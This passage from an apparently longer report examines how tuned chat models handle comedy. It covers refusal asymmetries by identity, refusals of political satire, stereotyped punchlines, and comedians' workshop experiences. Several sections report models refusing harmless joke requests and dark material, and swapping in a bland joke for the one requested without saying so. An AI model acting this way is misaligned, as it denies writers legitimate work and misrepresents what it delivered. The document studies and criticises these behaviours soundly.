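Using a different headline for each prompt stops a system from submitting the same joke 300 times, but not from reusing the same formula. Šuppa and colleagues had to forbid their system from opening jokes with "Nothing says..." or "Turns out...". The first formula also appears in HumorGen. Given a headline about a climate summit in Brazil, the SFT version wrote that "nothing says" progress like one example, and the DPO version wrote that "nothing screams" progress like another. Either joke could win its comparison. A judge can mark down a formula that is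 already a cliché, but can't tell from a single joke whether the model has used the same formula for the last 50 headlines.

A contest could test for this by having each system submit ten jokes for the same headline and asking voters to compare the sets. Organisers could also group the jokes by their central idea, as Jentzsch and Kersting did with ChatGPT's puns, and publish the effective number of ideas next to each system's rating.

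## What tuned models decline to joke about, and what they still write

A rating contest covers only the jokes a model agrees to write, and most researchers who count refusals study politics or hate speech, not comedy. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, they asked five chat models for jokes by one kind of person about another, then swapped speaker and target and asked again.

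### Swapping the speaker and the target

The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4, all at least a year old. The researchers wrote 80 request templates with blanks for a speaker and a target. Half were openly malicious, such as a request for a joke attacking the target for being lazy. The other half asked for something lighthearted or harmless, such as a joke for a TikTok skit about the target's funny habits.

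They filled the blanks from 33 identities in ten categories: race, religion, sexual orientation, sex, age, nationality, disability, body type, wealth and profession. This gave 121 pairs, including those in which the speaker and the target shared an identity. They also sent every request without naming a speaker, which brought the total to 12,320 requests per model.

GPT-4o classified each response by whether it contained a joke that met the request. A kind joke given in place of a requested cruel one therefore counted as a refusal, but the requested joke with a disclaimer did not. GPT-4o's labels matched a human annotator's on 97% of a sample of 1,540 responses.

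If RR(A→B) is the share of the 80 requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B, the asymmetry between two identities is

|RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|

For each category, the table shows the pair with the largest gap in refusal rates, in percentage points. The first column gives the direction that the models refused more often.

| Joke refused more often | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
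|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| American about Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Skinny about fat | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Software engineer about janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
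| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist about Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Teenager about senior citizen | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

The models refused jokes by men about women more often than jokes by women about men. Out of 80 requests, the gap was 26 for Claude, 20 for GPT-4o, 31 for DeepSeek and 17 for Gemini. Grok's gap of five could easily be chance. Most of the table fits the convention that comedians should "punch up" at people with more power, not down at people with less.

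Half of the requests were malicious, so many of these refusals are easy to defend, but any refusal rate above 50% must include some harmless requests. On average, the models other than Grok refused 71% of requests for jokes by Americans about Chinese people, compared with 41% for jokes by Chinese people about Americans. Even if they refused every malicious request for jokes about Chinese people, they must also have refused at least 42% of the harmless ones. For jokes by Christians about Muslims, where the average refusal rate was 73%, they must have refused at least 46% of the harmless requests.

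### Speaker or target

Kim and colleagues conclude that models treat privileged speakers more harshly. Their figures give at least as much support to the simpler explanation that models protect some targets more than others, whoever is speaking.

The requests without a speaker make it possible to separate the two. The study defines the speaker effect as

SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B)

where RR(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B when the request names no speaker. Naming a skinny speaker made Gemini refuse 21 points *fewer* jokes about fat people. Naming a fat speaker lowered its refusals of jokes about skinny people by only four points. Working backwards from the gap of 21 points in the table, Gemini must have refused jokes about fat people about 39 points more often than jokes about skinny people when nobody was named as the speaker. Naming the speakers reduced the asymmetry. In Claude,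 GPT-4o and DeepSeek too, the target accounts for nearly all of the gap between fat and skinny people, or more than all of it.

Some results suggest a penalty for the speaker, but they could be due to chance. Claude's refusal rate for jokes about bisexual people was 20 percentage points higher when the request named a straight speaker. But of the study's 440 comparisons of this kind, covering 88 pairs of different identities in five models, only eight show a statistically significant increase in refusals. Chance alone would produce about 11 at the usual threshold. Two of the eight are for Hindus and Muslims joking about Christians, which doesn't fit the idea that models penalise privilege.

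The leniency towards jokes about one's own group is much clearer. Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini all refused less often when the speaker shared the target's identity, for all 33 identities. Refusals of jokes about fat people fell by 31 to 45 percentage points when the speaker was also fat. Refusals also fell for privileged groups, by 21 to 43 points for white people joking about white people. The fall was 10 to 20 points for women joking about women and 4 to 28 points for men joking about men. Grok changed much less, though its refusals of jokes about Black people fell by 19 points when the speaker was Black.

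Benign violation theory would predict this, because a shared identity brings in a norm that makes the insult acceptable, much as the user's own request did in the Llama 2 roast. The models had evidently learned that norm, although they can't check whether a user belongs to the group.

The models also refused in different ways. Claude's refusals were mostly flat (87%), while DeepSeek usually suggested another approach without writing a joke (73%). GPT-4o flatly refused white speakers' jokes about Black people in 63% of cases. For Black speakers' jokes about white people, it did so in 25% of cases and more often wrote a milder joke instead.

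In a second test, Kim and colleagues gave the models 400 jokes that mention no identity and changed only the identities of the speaker and listener. The models judged the speaker's intention malicious 46% of the time when an able-bodied person was talking to a physically disabled person, and 21% of the time when the roles were reversed. With a separate set of jokes about identity, the models' judgements depended on the speaker and listener even when neither belonged to the group in the joke. The models judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73% of the time when a white person told them to a Black person, and 44% of the time when a Black person told them to a white person.

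The same words can mean different things from different people, so judging them differently isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers accept this and object mainly to the models' confidence, since the models could answer that the intention was uncertain but rarely did. This suggests that models rely heavily on identity labels to judge whether a joke is harmful, which would explain many refusals of harmless requests.

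The study can't show that safety tuning caused these gaps, because it includes no base models. The models may also have learned them from web text, which contains plenty of argument about who may joke about whom. Grok's small gaps suggest that a developer's choices matter, but even Grok's refusal rate was 25 percentage points higher for jokes by white people about Black people than for the reverse.

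### Politics, violence and sex

Models can also decline to write political satire because its target is a ruler who punishes critics. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of the requests about places that permit such criticism and 34% of those about places that restrict it.

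AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but not one against the king of Thailand or China's leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a protest flyer. The requests came from Australia, so no local law prevented the models from answering. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* dates the requests to March 2026.

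A model's explanation for a refusal is poor evidence of the cause. Some models' replies to the Oversight Board attributed refusals to a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models criticised other named leaders on request. The board couldn't tell whether this pattern came from the training text, the tuning or deliberate restrictions.

A satirist who wants to mock the same ruler would probably meet similar refusals, although a protest poem isn't necessarily funny. The board also requested satire that mentions or justifies violence. According to its *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026), the models refused most of these requests whatever the country. The rate combines both kinds of request, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to a writer who only wants to mock violence.

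Refusal rates differ widely between models, and between settings of the same model. SpeechMap, an open research project that asks models to write contentious material, has collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. Of these, 64% complied with the request, 28% refused and 7% were evasive. Grok 4.20 complied with 98% of requests when it reasoned before answering, but 63% when it didn't. The project suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning can change behaviour that developers aren't monitoring, as it apparently did with Olmo 3's safety score.

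Model judges add some uncertainty here too. When SpeechMap replaced its judge, about 5% of the verdicts changed, mostly on evasive answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance rate fell from 35% to 29%, although its answers were the same. SpeechMap's requests aren't specifically comic, but the project reports that some models resist satire.

Developers' written rules allow more sexual and gory material than their reputation suggests. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, reproduces one from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave. The rule forbids erotica and extreme gore except in creative and other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate. One of the rule's examples marks "I can't help with generating erotic content" as a bad answer and a factual explanation of sex as a good one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published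 in January 2026, lists refusing to engage with fiction among the faults of an over-cautious assistant.

Rules like these can allow a dark joke in a comedy script but not elsewhere. The model therefore has to recognise the context, but the identity study suggests that models often judge context by a few conspicuous words.

### Whether refusals have risen or fallen

The best early evidence on safety data comes from Llama 2, because Touvron and colleagues varied only the amount of that data. They tuned six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data greatly improved answers to risky prompts, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

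Mistaken refusals still rose as the safety data increased, from about 15% to 27% on the team's 210 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts. A developer who watched only the average helpfulness score would have missed this. The team didn't measure humour, so the experiment shows that safety data can make a model overcautious, but not whether it makes the model less funny.

Since then, outright refusals of controversial requests have become less common. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, describes a series of its own tests in *That Violates My Policies* (2025). In February 2024, most of the six leading systems it tested refused more than 40% of its prompts, according to a summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. By April 2025, some models had become more open, and the group later reported that outright refusal had become rare.

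Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, also found that refusals fell from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Every two weeks, they asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics, and GPT-5 refused less often on nearly all of them. But refusals also rose on some topics without any announcement. GPT-4.1 refused much more text about Israel from August 2025, and GPT-5 started refusing text about abortion medication in September.

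These tests used political and social prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about jokes. A model that will repeat an encyclopedia article about religion may still refuse to write a joke about religion. The fall has also been uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored low on SpeechMap.

Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean that users get what they ask for. The Future of Free Speech reports that researchers at Princeton asked models for social media posts opposing a particular view, and some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. These answers would be counted as successes in a study that measured only refusals. A model asked for a roast could similarly write a tribute instead.

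### Stereotyped jokes that models still write

Tuned models also write jokes that their developers would presumably prefer them not to. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) asked six tuned open models to write funny endings for 10,000 joke set-ups from Reddit. Three of the models were OLMo-2 models of different sizes, two came from Mistral, and one was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose set-ups that contained no stereotype but came from jokes that did. The models could therefore finish them innocently, although a stereotyped punchline was always available.

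A small classifier trained to detect stereotypes flagged 55% of the finished jokes on average, and a model judge flagged 58%. The toxicity figures differed much more, at 71% from a classifier and 35% from the model judge, so neither is reliable.

The researchers chose these set-ups because the stereotype classifier had flagged the original jokes, so the percentages don't describe ordinary requests for jokes, and the human versions would have scored 100% by design. The models' 55% is high for safety-trained assistants, but it doesn't show that they stereotype more than people do.

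Prompting changed the results only modestly. When Dogra and colleagues told the models to imitate famous comedians such as Joan Rivers and Richard Pryor, the share of jokes that classifiers labelled as stereotyped rose to 59%, and the share labelled as toxic rose to 76%. Telling models not to be offensive reduced the share of stereotyped jokes from 61% to 52% in one OLMo-2 model and from 61% to 44% in a Mistral model, but it reduced toxicity by only one or two points.

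The team had expected safety training to make stereotyped punchlines less probable, but in the OLMo-2 models they were very slightly more probable. The typical probability of each token was about 6.3% in strongly stereotyped punchlines and 5.9% in those without stereotypes. In the other three models, the strongly stereotyped punchlines were less probable, at 6.4% compared with 7.1%. None of these differences suggests that training did much to suppress stereotyped punchlines, but the measurements cover only punchlines that the models actually produced. The study also had no base models for comparison, so it can't show how many stereotyped jokes tuning had already prevented.

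### Are the offensive jokes funnier?

Dogra and colleagues then compared the jokes' humour scores. They report in their abstract that stereotyped or toxic jokes scored 10% to 21% higher, but the upper figures come from individual models. Averaged over all six models, stereotyped jokes scored about 7% higher and toxic jokes about 6% higher.

The scores came from a model the team had trained to predict upvotes on Reddit's joke forum. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned that forum's taste, and Tikhonov and Ivanov found that Reddit votes are a poor guide to what other audiences find funny.

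A language model used as a second judge also gave the offensive jokes higher ratings. It rated 81% of the strongly stereotyped jokes "hilarious", compared with 69% of those without stereotypes, and about 90% of the mildly toxic jokes, compared with 62% of the non-toxic ones. However, the judge was very lenient, rating most of a small model's jokes hilarious, and the overall correlations with humour were weak, at 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity.

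For the check against human opinion, Dogra and colleagues used different material, satirical headlines that language models had written from serious ones in an earlier project. People had already marked each headline as funny or not, and a model judge looked for stereotypes in both groups. The paper gives percentages, and the counts below are the smallest that reproduce them.

| Writer of the satire | Stereotyped among funny headlines | Stereotyped among unfunny headlines |
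|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 (20%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 (21%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 8 of 34 (24%) | 10 of 65 (15%) |

In all three rows, the funny headlines contained stereotypes more often than the unfunny ones, with overall rates of 21% and 13%. In a sample this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about 8% of the time, so the human evidence is suggestive at best.

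The toxicity results are even less informative. The judge labelled about 82% of the serious headlines toxic before any model turned them into satire, possibly because of news about violence and death. It rated ChatGPT-3.5's funny headlines less toxic than its unfunny ones, but rated the other two writers' funny headlines slightly more toxic than their unfunny ones.

It's still plausible that people find some offensive jokes funnier, since a stereotype is an easy way to supply the violation that benign violation theory says a joke needs. If developers train a model to maximise a humour score that rewards stereotypes, the model will learn to use them more, and safety data will have to counteract that training.

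Newer models may write fewer toxic or stereotyped jokes. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal is Not Safety!*, mainly study whether models add such material when they rewrite ordinary text as comedy. As a baseline, they asked five recent models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to continue humorous texts. GPT-5.1 judged the results and people reviewed its verdicts. Depending on the model, 3% to 10% of the jokes were toxic to some degree and 3% to 7% contained stereotypes.

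These rates are far lower than those in the 2025 study, but the texts and judges were different. The humour judge was stricter, rating no more than about 5% of any model's baseline jokes "hilarious" on the same three-point scale. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether models have improved or by how much.

### How a model can refuse harmless jokes and write harmful ones

Whether a model refuses usually depends on what it recognises in the request, but a stereotype may appear only in the punchline. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model declines to write a lighthearted joke by a Jewish speaker about a Muslim's funny habits, on the grounds that such jokes could promote harmful stereotypes. The request looks risky before any joke is written because it names two religious groups.

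A neutral set-up contains no such warning. In an example from Dogra and colleagues, an OLMo-2 model finished a joke with a pun on "bar", meaning both a standard and a pub counter, which relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman. The word "bar" is inoffensive, and the harm depends on the reader connecting the pun with that stereotype. A model can reproduce the connection simply because it appears in many jokes in the training text.

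Models also have trouble recognising this kind of harm afterwards. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a test set for detecting harmful humour, separates explicit from implicit harm. It cites earlier work in which models misjudged whether workplace jokes were appropriate, especially when the offence was implicit. According to Cui and colleagues, its own results show that models still find implicitly harmful humour difficult to detect.

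Training on explicit cases could therefore make a model more likely to refuse requests that contain identity words without making it much better at detecting stereotypes in its own jokes. That would explain why the same model can seem too strict with some jokes and too lax with others. This is an inference, since the identity study and the Reddit study didn't test the same models.

A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two models each receive 50 harmless requests for jokes and 50 cruel ones. One refuses all the cruel requests and the other refuses all the harmless ones. Both have a refusal rate of 50%, but only the first refused the right requests. Even that model might use stereotypes, such as the drunken Irishman, in many of the jokes it writes.

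Refusal counts can also miss bland jokes that replace the ones requested. If a model answers all 100 requests with the scarecrow joke, researchers who look only for apologies and warnings will record a refusal rate of zero. Kim and colleagues' stricter rule checks whether the joke matches the request, and would count nearly all of those answers as refusals. When GPT-4o failed to supply the joke that their requests described, it wrote a different one about a third of the time. Someone who saw only the replacement would have no reason to suspect a refusal and might conclude that GPT-4o wasn't very good at writing jokes.

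## What comedians report when they write with chat models

The most detailed evidence on whether chat models are useful to people who write comedy for a living comes from workshops that Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind held with twenty professional comedians in 2023. The comedians found the models helpful for drafts and structure but poor at jokes. They also complained about refusals and about how the models handled different identities.

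### Three hours with ChatGPT or Bard

The team recruited comedians who performed live and already used AI in their work. Ten came to a workshop at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten more each joined one of three later online workshops. Each workshop lasted three hours, and the team paid each comedian £300.

Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing alone with a chat model. The team asked for material they would be comfortable presenting as comedy, though it didn't have to be finished. The comedians could ask the model for new jokes, develop one over several prompts, or have it rework something they had already written. In Edinburgh everyone used ChatGPT-3.5 through a plain text window. The online groups used their own accounts with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 or Google's Bard. Newer models have since replaced all three. Afterwards the comedians filled in surveys and talked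 in groups for an hour.

One survey produced a Creativity Support Index, a standard score for tools that people use in creative work. It covers six qualities: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. Each person answers two questions about each quality on a scale from 1 to 10. They then go through the 15 possible pairs of qualities and pick the one that matters more to them in each pair. If *s_k* is the total of the two answers about quality *k*, and *n_k* is the number of times the person picked that quality, the score is

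CSI = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … + s₆n₆) / 3

The picks always add up to 15, so someone who answers 10 to everything scores 20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100.

The comedians' average score was 54.6, on a scale where Mirowski and colleagues describe 50 as mediocre and 90 as excellent. Answering every question at the midpoint of its scale, 5.5, would give 55, so as a group the comedians were almost exactly neutral. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.1.

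The average was 50 in August and 60 in December, which the team didn't consider a significant change. With ten people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The two groups also differed in who took part and which models they used.

Most of the comedians enjoyed writing with the models, but most took no pride in the results and didn't find them unique. Improvisers, actors, directors and dancers gave higher scores than full-time stand-ups, perhaps because an improviser can build a scene around an odd line, while a stand-up needs the line itself to get a laugh. People who had already performed AI-written material and people who wrote at least partly in a language other than English also gave higher scores.

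These scores are probably too favourable to the models. The team acknowledges that comedians who already used AI were likely to judge it more favourably than comedians in general.

The group discussions have a different weakness. Before the workshops, the team expected complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context, and they asked about all four, so it's unsurprising that all four came up. The specific incidents comedians described are better evidence than the list of topics.

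### Bland drafts

Six comedians called the models' writing bland or generic. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Another kept adding instructions to the prompt and still got what they called a straight-laced, linear approach to comedy.

The models did better with the parts of comedy writing that don't have to be funny. Comedians used them to brainstorm, criticise drafts, translate and plan choreography. Several valued getting a bad first draft immediately because they could improve it, and one got a scene with a usable structure. The jokes mostly came from the comedians. One said the model could supply a setup but they usually wrote the punchline themselves, and another said the only funny thing in their text was a joke they had put in the prompt.

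This complaint is that the model did the job badly, not that it refused. "Bland" could describe a single dull scene or a long run of similar ones, and the team didn't count repeated ideas, so the workshops can't show how much of the problem was a lack of range.

### Refusals of dark, sexual and offensive material

Seven of the twenty comedians said they were frustrated that they couldn't use the models for sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes. One who often writes dark material said that the model seemed to treat it as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped producing anything. A safety response like this makes sense for someone in distress, but it made the tool useless to a comedian working on an act.

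Some complaints aren't about refusals. One comedian was disappointed that a scene wasn't "a little bit offensive". It sounds as if the model wrote the scene but kept it mild. Kim and colleagues would have counted that as a refusal only if the comedian had asked for something offensive.

Several comedians objected to the timing of the moderation more than to moderation itself. Comedians often start with crude or unfair material, discover what is funny about it, and then decide what they can say to an audience. A model that removes the offence from the first draft takes that decision away from the writer before they have explored the idea. One comedian pointed out that writers already throw away what they don't like, and another wanted performers to control the filter settings.

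### Unequal treatment of identity

One comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, and the model responded with a statement about fostering a respectful and inclusive environment. Another comedian then pointed out that a model had written a monologue from a white man's perspective without objection.

This is a weak experiment because it compares single requests with different wording. A monologue *about* a group is more likely to generalise than one *from the perspective of* a single person. But Kim and colleagues later measured similar gaps in newer models using matched requests, so the difference the comedians saw probably wasn't just chance.

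Mirowski and colleagues also group several different kinds of incident under identity. A comedian whose show is about who decides what counts as politically correct said the model had taken out the "gay language". Another couldn't use the words "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to say the same thing. This comedian argued that such restrictions create an extra hurdle for people of colour, who are more likely to need to write about those subjects.

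Comedians also reported some failures that refusals don't explain. When one comedian switched to Indian languages, the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Another set a scene in Sweden and got names that weren't typically Swedish. Some comedians blamed a lack of people like them in the training text. Chat models also reuse a small set of character names in ordinary fiction, which may have contributed here.

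If a developer removed every safety refusal, the model might write the monologue about Asian women, but Maria, Evan and Lexi would probably still appear in it, and the jokes might be just as bland.

### One standard of harmlessness

Mirowski and colleagues trace many of these problems to the idea of a single standard of harmlessness for everyone. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Mirowski and colleagues argue that these criteria leave open whose idea of harm applies. The criteria also suit fiction poorly, since a comic character may need to be neither honest nor harmless.

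The argument depends on a distinction between offensive language and harmful speech. Some words are offensive in most settings but not in all. A reclaimed slur, for example, can be friendly between members of the group and abusive from an outsider. Performers also use offensive language to mock people in power, or to process their own experience of violence or harassment. At a comedy club, the audience can tell how to take such language from the performer's identity, the venue and sometimes an explicit warning.

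Most of those clues disappear when a joke is text in a chat window. Raters don't know who will perform it or for whom, and the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the performer and audience affect it only if the prompt mentions them. The team cites a similar failure in social media moderation, where automatic hate-speech detectors have suppressed posts by drag queens and posts in African-American English.

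The team proposes community-based alignment as a remedy. A community, such as a group of comedians and their audience, would agree on its own values and acceptable language, then train or adapt a model to follow them. A simpler version would use only feedback and writing from the community's members. Developers already let customers fine-tune many models, so the team thinks the harder problem is organisational, because somebody has to collect the data responsibly and decide who controls it.

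The team also cautions that a global standard prevents some harm, and that a small community may be worse at preventing it. They suggest that comedians could be accountable for what they perform, and they don't extend their argument to comedy that spreads hatred against a group. Reclaimed slurs are also difficult because a comedian can use one as a member of the group, but a language model can't be a member. People may therefore object to the word even if the model uses it exactly as the comedian would.

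Research on joke ratings gives the proposal some support. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that one audience's preferences can be nearly useless for predicting another's, so it makes sense to ask the audience that will hear the joke. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on New Yorker readers' votes also showed that a model can learn one readership's taste from a few thousand examples.

But a community model could still be repetitive, because preference training would favour the majority taste within the community, just as it does among general raters. Community-based alignment therefore suits complaints about offence and identity better than complaints about repetition. The team didn't build such a model, so the workshops didn't show whether comedians would prefer it.

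### Experience, audience and delivery

Most participants thought different safety filtering or tuning could ease the problems with moderation. They were less hopeful about limits they didn't blame on tuning.

Many comedians said that good comedy depends on personal experience. They draw on memories, people they know and remarks that stayed with them for years, and they use their experience of past shows to guess what will work. Base models have no personal experience either, so tuning can't have removed it. The lack of experience is a stronger objection to a model performing as itself than to one used as a writing tool, because comedians can type their own stories into the prompt. Base models were also trained on many first-person anecdotes and can imitate them, though audiences may not accept an invented one.

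One comedian said that the model had no perspective and so couldn't take risks. This apparent lack of experience may partly be neutrality learned in tuning, because developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides. A base model continuing an angry monologue has had no such training.

Comedians also said that the models lacked information about where the material would be performed. A joke that works in India may not work in Britain, and the same is true of Los Angeles and Raleigh. A prompt can name the city and describe the crowd, but a comedian on stage also responds to who is in the room and what has just happened there. The models in the workshops also produced only text, without the delivery that lets a good actor make ordinary text enjoyable, but neither limitation explains why the text itself was bland.

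A later experiment suggests that a model doesn't need a human life to draw on for its jokes. The prompt in *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) told a model to introduce itself as an AI comedian and joke from that perspective, with pauses after the punchlines. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 코미디언이 인간보다 더 웃기다고?*, the researchers had interviewed five human comedians and analysed 50 stand-up videos. In one of the model's jokes, the AI has been dumped by three robot vacuum cleaners, one of which blames its charging dock.

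The researchers compared this machine character with a GPT model told only to host a talk show and tell jokes. The 32 participants rated the machine character significantly funnier. They said they had already heard the GPT model's jokes, on subjects such as supermarket shopping, and complained that each joke started before they had finished with the last one, whereas the machine character paused for four seconds after a punchline.

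Changing the prompt and the timing improved the act without retraining. But the two versions differed in character, comic technique and timing, so the result can't show how much the machine's point of view contributed. It also doesn't show that a model could write convincingly about a human comedian's divorce.

### A survey of 45 stand-ups

For their July 2026 paper, Cui and colleagues gave a questionnaire to a larger group of 45 performers in one stand-up community, whose theatre puts on shows in Chinese and English. The performers were aged 20 to 59, and their experience ranged from fewer than 50 shows to more than 300.

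| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model to refine and review scripts | 71.1% of performers | 32 of 45 |
| Use a model to find topics or joke ideas | 46.7% of performers | 21 of 45 |
| Intend to use models more | 64.4% of performers | 29 of 45 |
| Have met safety refusals | 31.4% of AI users | 11 of 35 |

More of the performers used models to edit material than to invent it. Finding a better word for an existing joke demands less of a model than writing a new one. The survey had no question about whether the models' suggestions were funny, so the performers' wish to use models more isn't evidence that the models have become good comedy writers.

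Nine of the eleven performers who had met refusals had met them only occasionally. The figure counts people rather than requests, so a performer refused once in a thousand requests would count the same as one refused once in two. The figure therefore can't be compared with the refusal rates in tests such as Kim and colleagues'.

Performers who had met refusals were more eager than others to increase their use of models. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals don't deter people, and suggest that comedians may have trouble recognising unsafe material. A simpler explanation is that the most eager users send more requests and so meet more refusals. A comedian may also know that a joke is offensive and still want help with it.

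Performers with 50 to 99 shows were the most likely to use AI, with 83.3% using it to refine scripts and 66.7% to find topics. Those percentages could come from a group as small as six people, so they are weak evidence of how experience affects the use of AI. The whole sample also came from one community, and performers elsewhere may be less enthusiastic.

### Comedians who blame the training

The humorist Simon Rich made the most direct case against tuning in *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares* (Time, August 2023). He agreed with friends that ChatGPT was terrible at jokes, but said it was terrible "on purpose", because OpenAI had trained it to be predictable and unthreatening. He thought much more highly of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model that predates ChatGPT.

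Artdaily's *If Artificial Intelligence is coming for comedy writers, Simon Rich is ready* reports that Rich first tried an unreleased OpenAI system in 2022, through a school friend who worked there, and doubted he could top its imitations of headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. *As an aspiring screenwriter, AI comedy is good but not good enough* (Nikcevic, 2024) quotes several headlines from Rich's essay, including one in which a Batman film's budget grows because the director insists on using the real Batman, and another that depends on an obscene film title.

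The Batman joke would offend almost nobody, so there is no obvious reason safety training would make ChatGPT avoid it. If ChatGPT was also worse at harmless headlines, another part of post-training may be responsible, or the comparison may have been unfair. A list of satirical headlines suits a base model, which only has to continue the pattern. Rich also printed headlines he liked, and readers can't tell how many he discarded. West and Potts found that a base model's best poems could win contests for originality even though its typical poems ranked badly, and the same could be true of headlines.

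Rich's account is still useful because he had tried a base model, which most comedians haven't. Someone who has used only ChatGPT can report that it wrote a dull scene or refused to write a cruel one, but can't know what the model would have written before tuning. The workshops had the same limitation, because the team chose popular chat models that comedians could easily get. The team also acknowledged that more complex prompting might have produced better writing.

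A workshop could test the cause more directly by giving comedians a base model and its tuned version without saying which is which. The organisers would need to give the base model suitable examples to continue, ask both models for harmless and risky material, and keep both the failures and the successes. The comedians could then compare the two models' best jokes, their typical jokes and how much work it took to find something usable.

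Comedians can judge whether a chat model is useful to them much better than they can judge why it writes the way it does. A writer who says that a dreadful draft helped them start can be right even if the draft is rated low for funniness. But a useful tool doesn't necessarily lead to a better show, and the workshops didn't test the finished material on an audience.

### Accounts from 2024 to 2026

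Later accounts are mostly interviews and essays by individual comedians, and describe a similar division of labour. The musical comedian Anesti Danelis told BBC's *No laughing matter* in 2024 that ChatGPT wrote some rubbish jokes but was good for brainstorming. He said it gave him ideas he wouldn't have had for songs about bisexual dilemmas and being an immigrant child. It also suggested a running order for his show and explained each song's place in it. His experience is a counterexample to the refusals of identity-related material in the 2023 workshops, though he was asking for song ideas rather than insults.

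Associated Press (2025) reported in December that the comedian Jon Lajoie had asked ChatGPT to help with a bizarre film idea and got something "super boring" about a grandmother's dentures and a talking raccoon. An odd premise can still be bland. Lajoie had more success using AI to animate a podcast hosted by a talking baby, which attracted millions of views, but AI didn't write the punchlines.

The same news agency report, also published by Castanet as *Can AI ever be funny?*, describes how the comedian King Willonius makes AI video parodies. He starts with his own notes and comic angle, refines them with a chatbot, and then uses other tools to generate video and music from the result. He wouldn't simply ask a chatbot for a joke. Caleb Warren, one of the psychologists who proposed the benign violation theory, said in the report that the ideas behind the humour still come from the comedian.

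Short (2026), in *Can AI have a role in writing comedy?*, argues that AI pushes comedians towards the average. He teaches comedy, and he describes watching an act that was well structured but felt hollow. When he asked the performer whether AI had written it, the performer said yes. Short recognised this act, but he couldn't know how many others he had missed. He discourages beginners from relying on the tools because he thinks beginners learn by struggling and failing, which would be a reason for caution even if the jokes were excellent. He also thinks AI can help people who have difficulty organising ideas or writing them down.

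For his 2026 Edinburgh show, Garrett Millerick built an AI replica of himself from everything he had said on stage, in broadcasts and on podcasts, and spent months talking to it, according to The Comic's *Garrett Millerick* (2026). This is close to community-based alignment, but for one person. The List's *Garrett Millerick* called the replica funny and better than many of the festival's human performers, though not good enough to win its main comedy award.

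That is a much warmer verdict than most comedians give ordinary chatbots. The replica had a particular person's opinions and way of speaking, which the 2023 participants had found missing from the chatbots they used. But Millerick also chose its material, and an hour-long show was built around it. The reviews don't establish whether he retrained a model's weights or supplied his old material as a prompt, so it is unclear whether the replica overcame the effects of tuning or was a tuned model with better material to imitate.

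## Attempts to bring the range back

Retraining a model and changing its prompt are different tests of what tuning does to comedy, so it matters which one Garrett Millerick did. If a new prompt brings the range back, tuning had only suppressed it. Retraining is harder to interpret because it can teach a model new jokes as well as bring back old ones.

### Asking for five jokes and their probabilities

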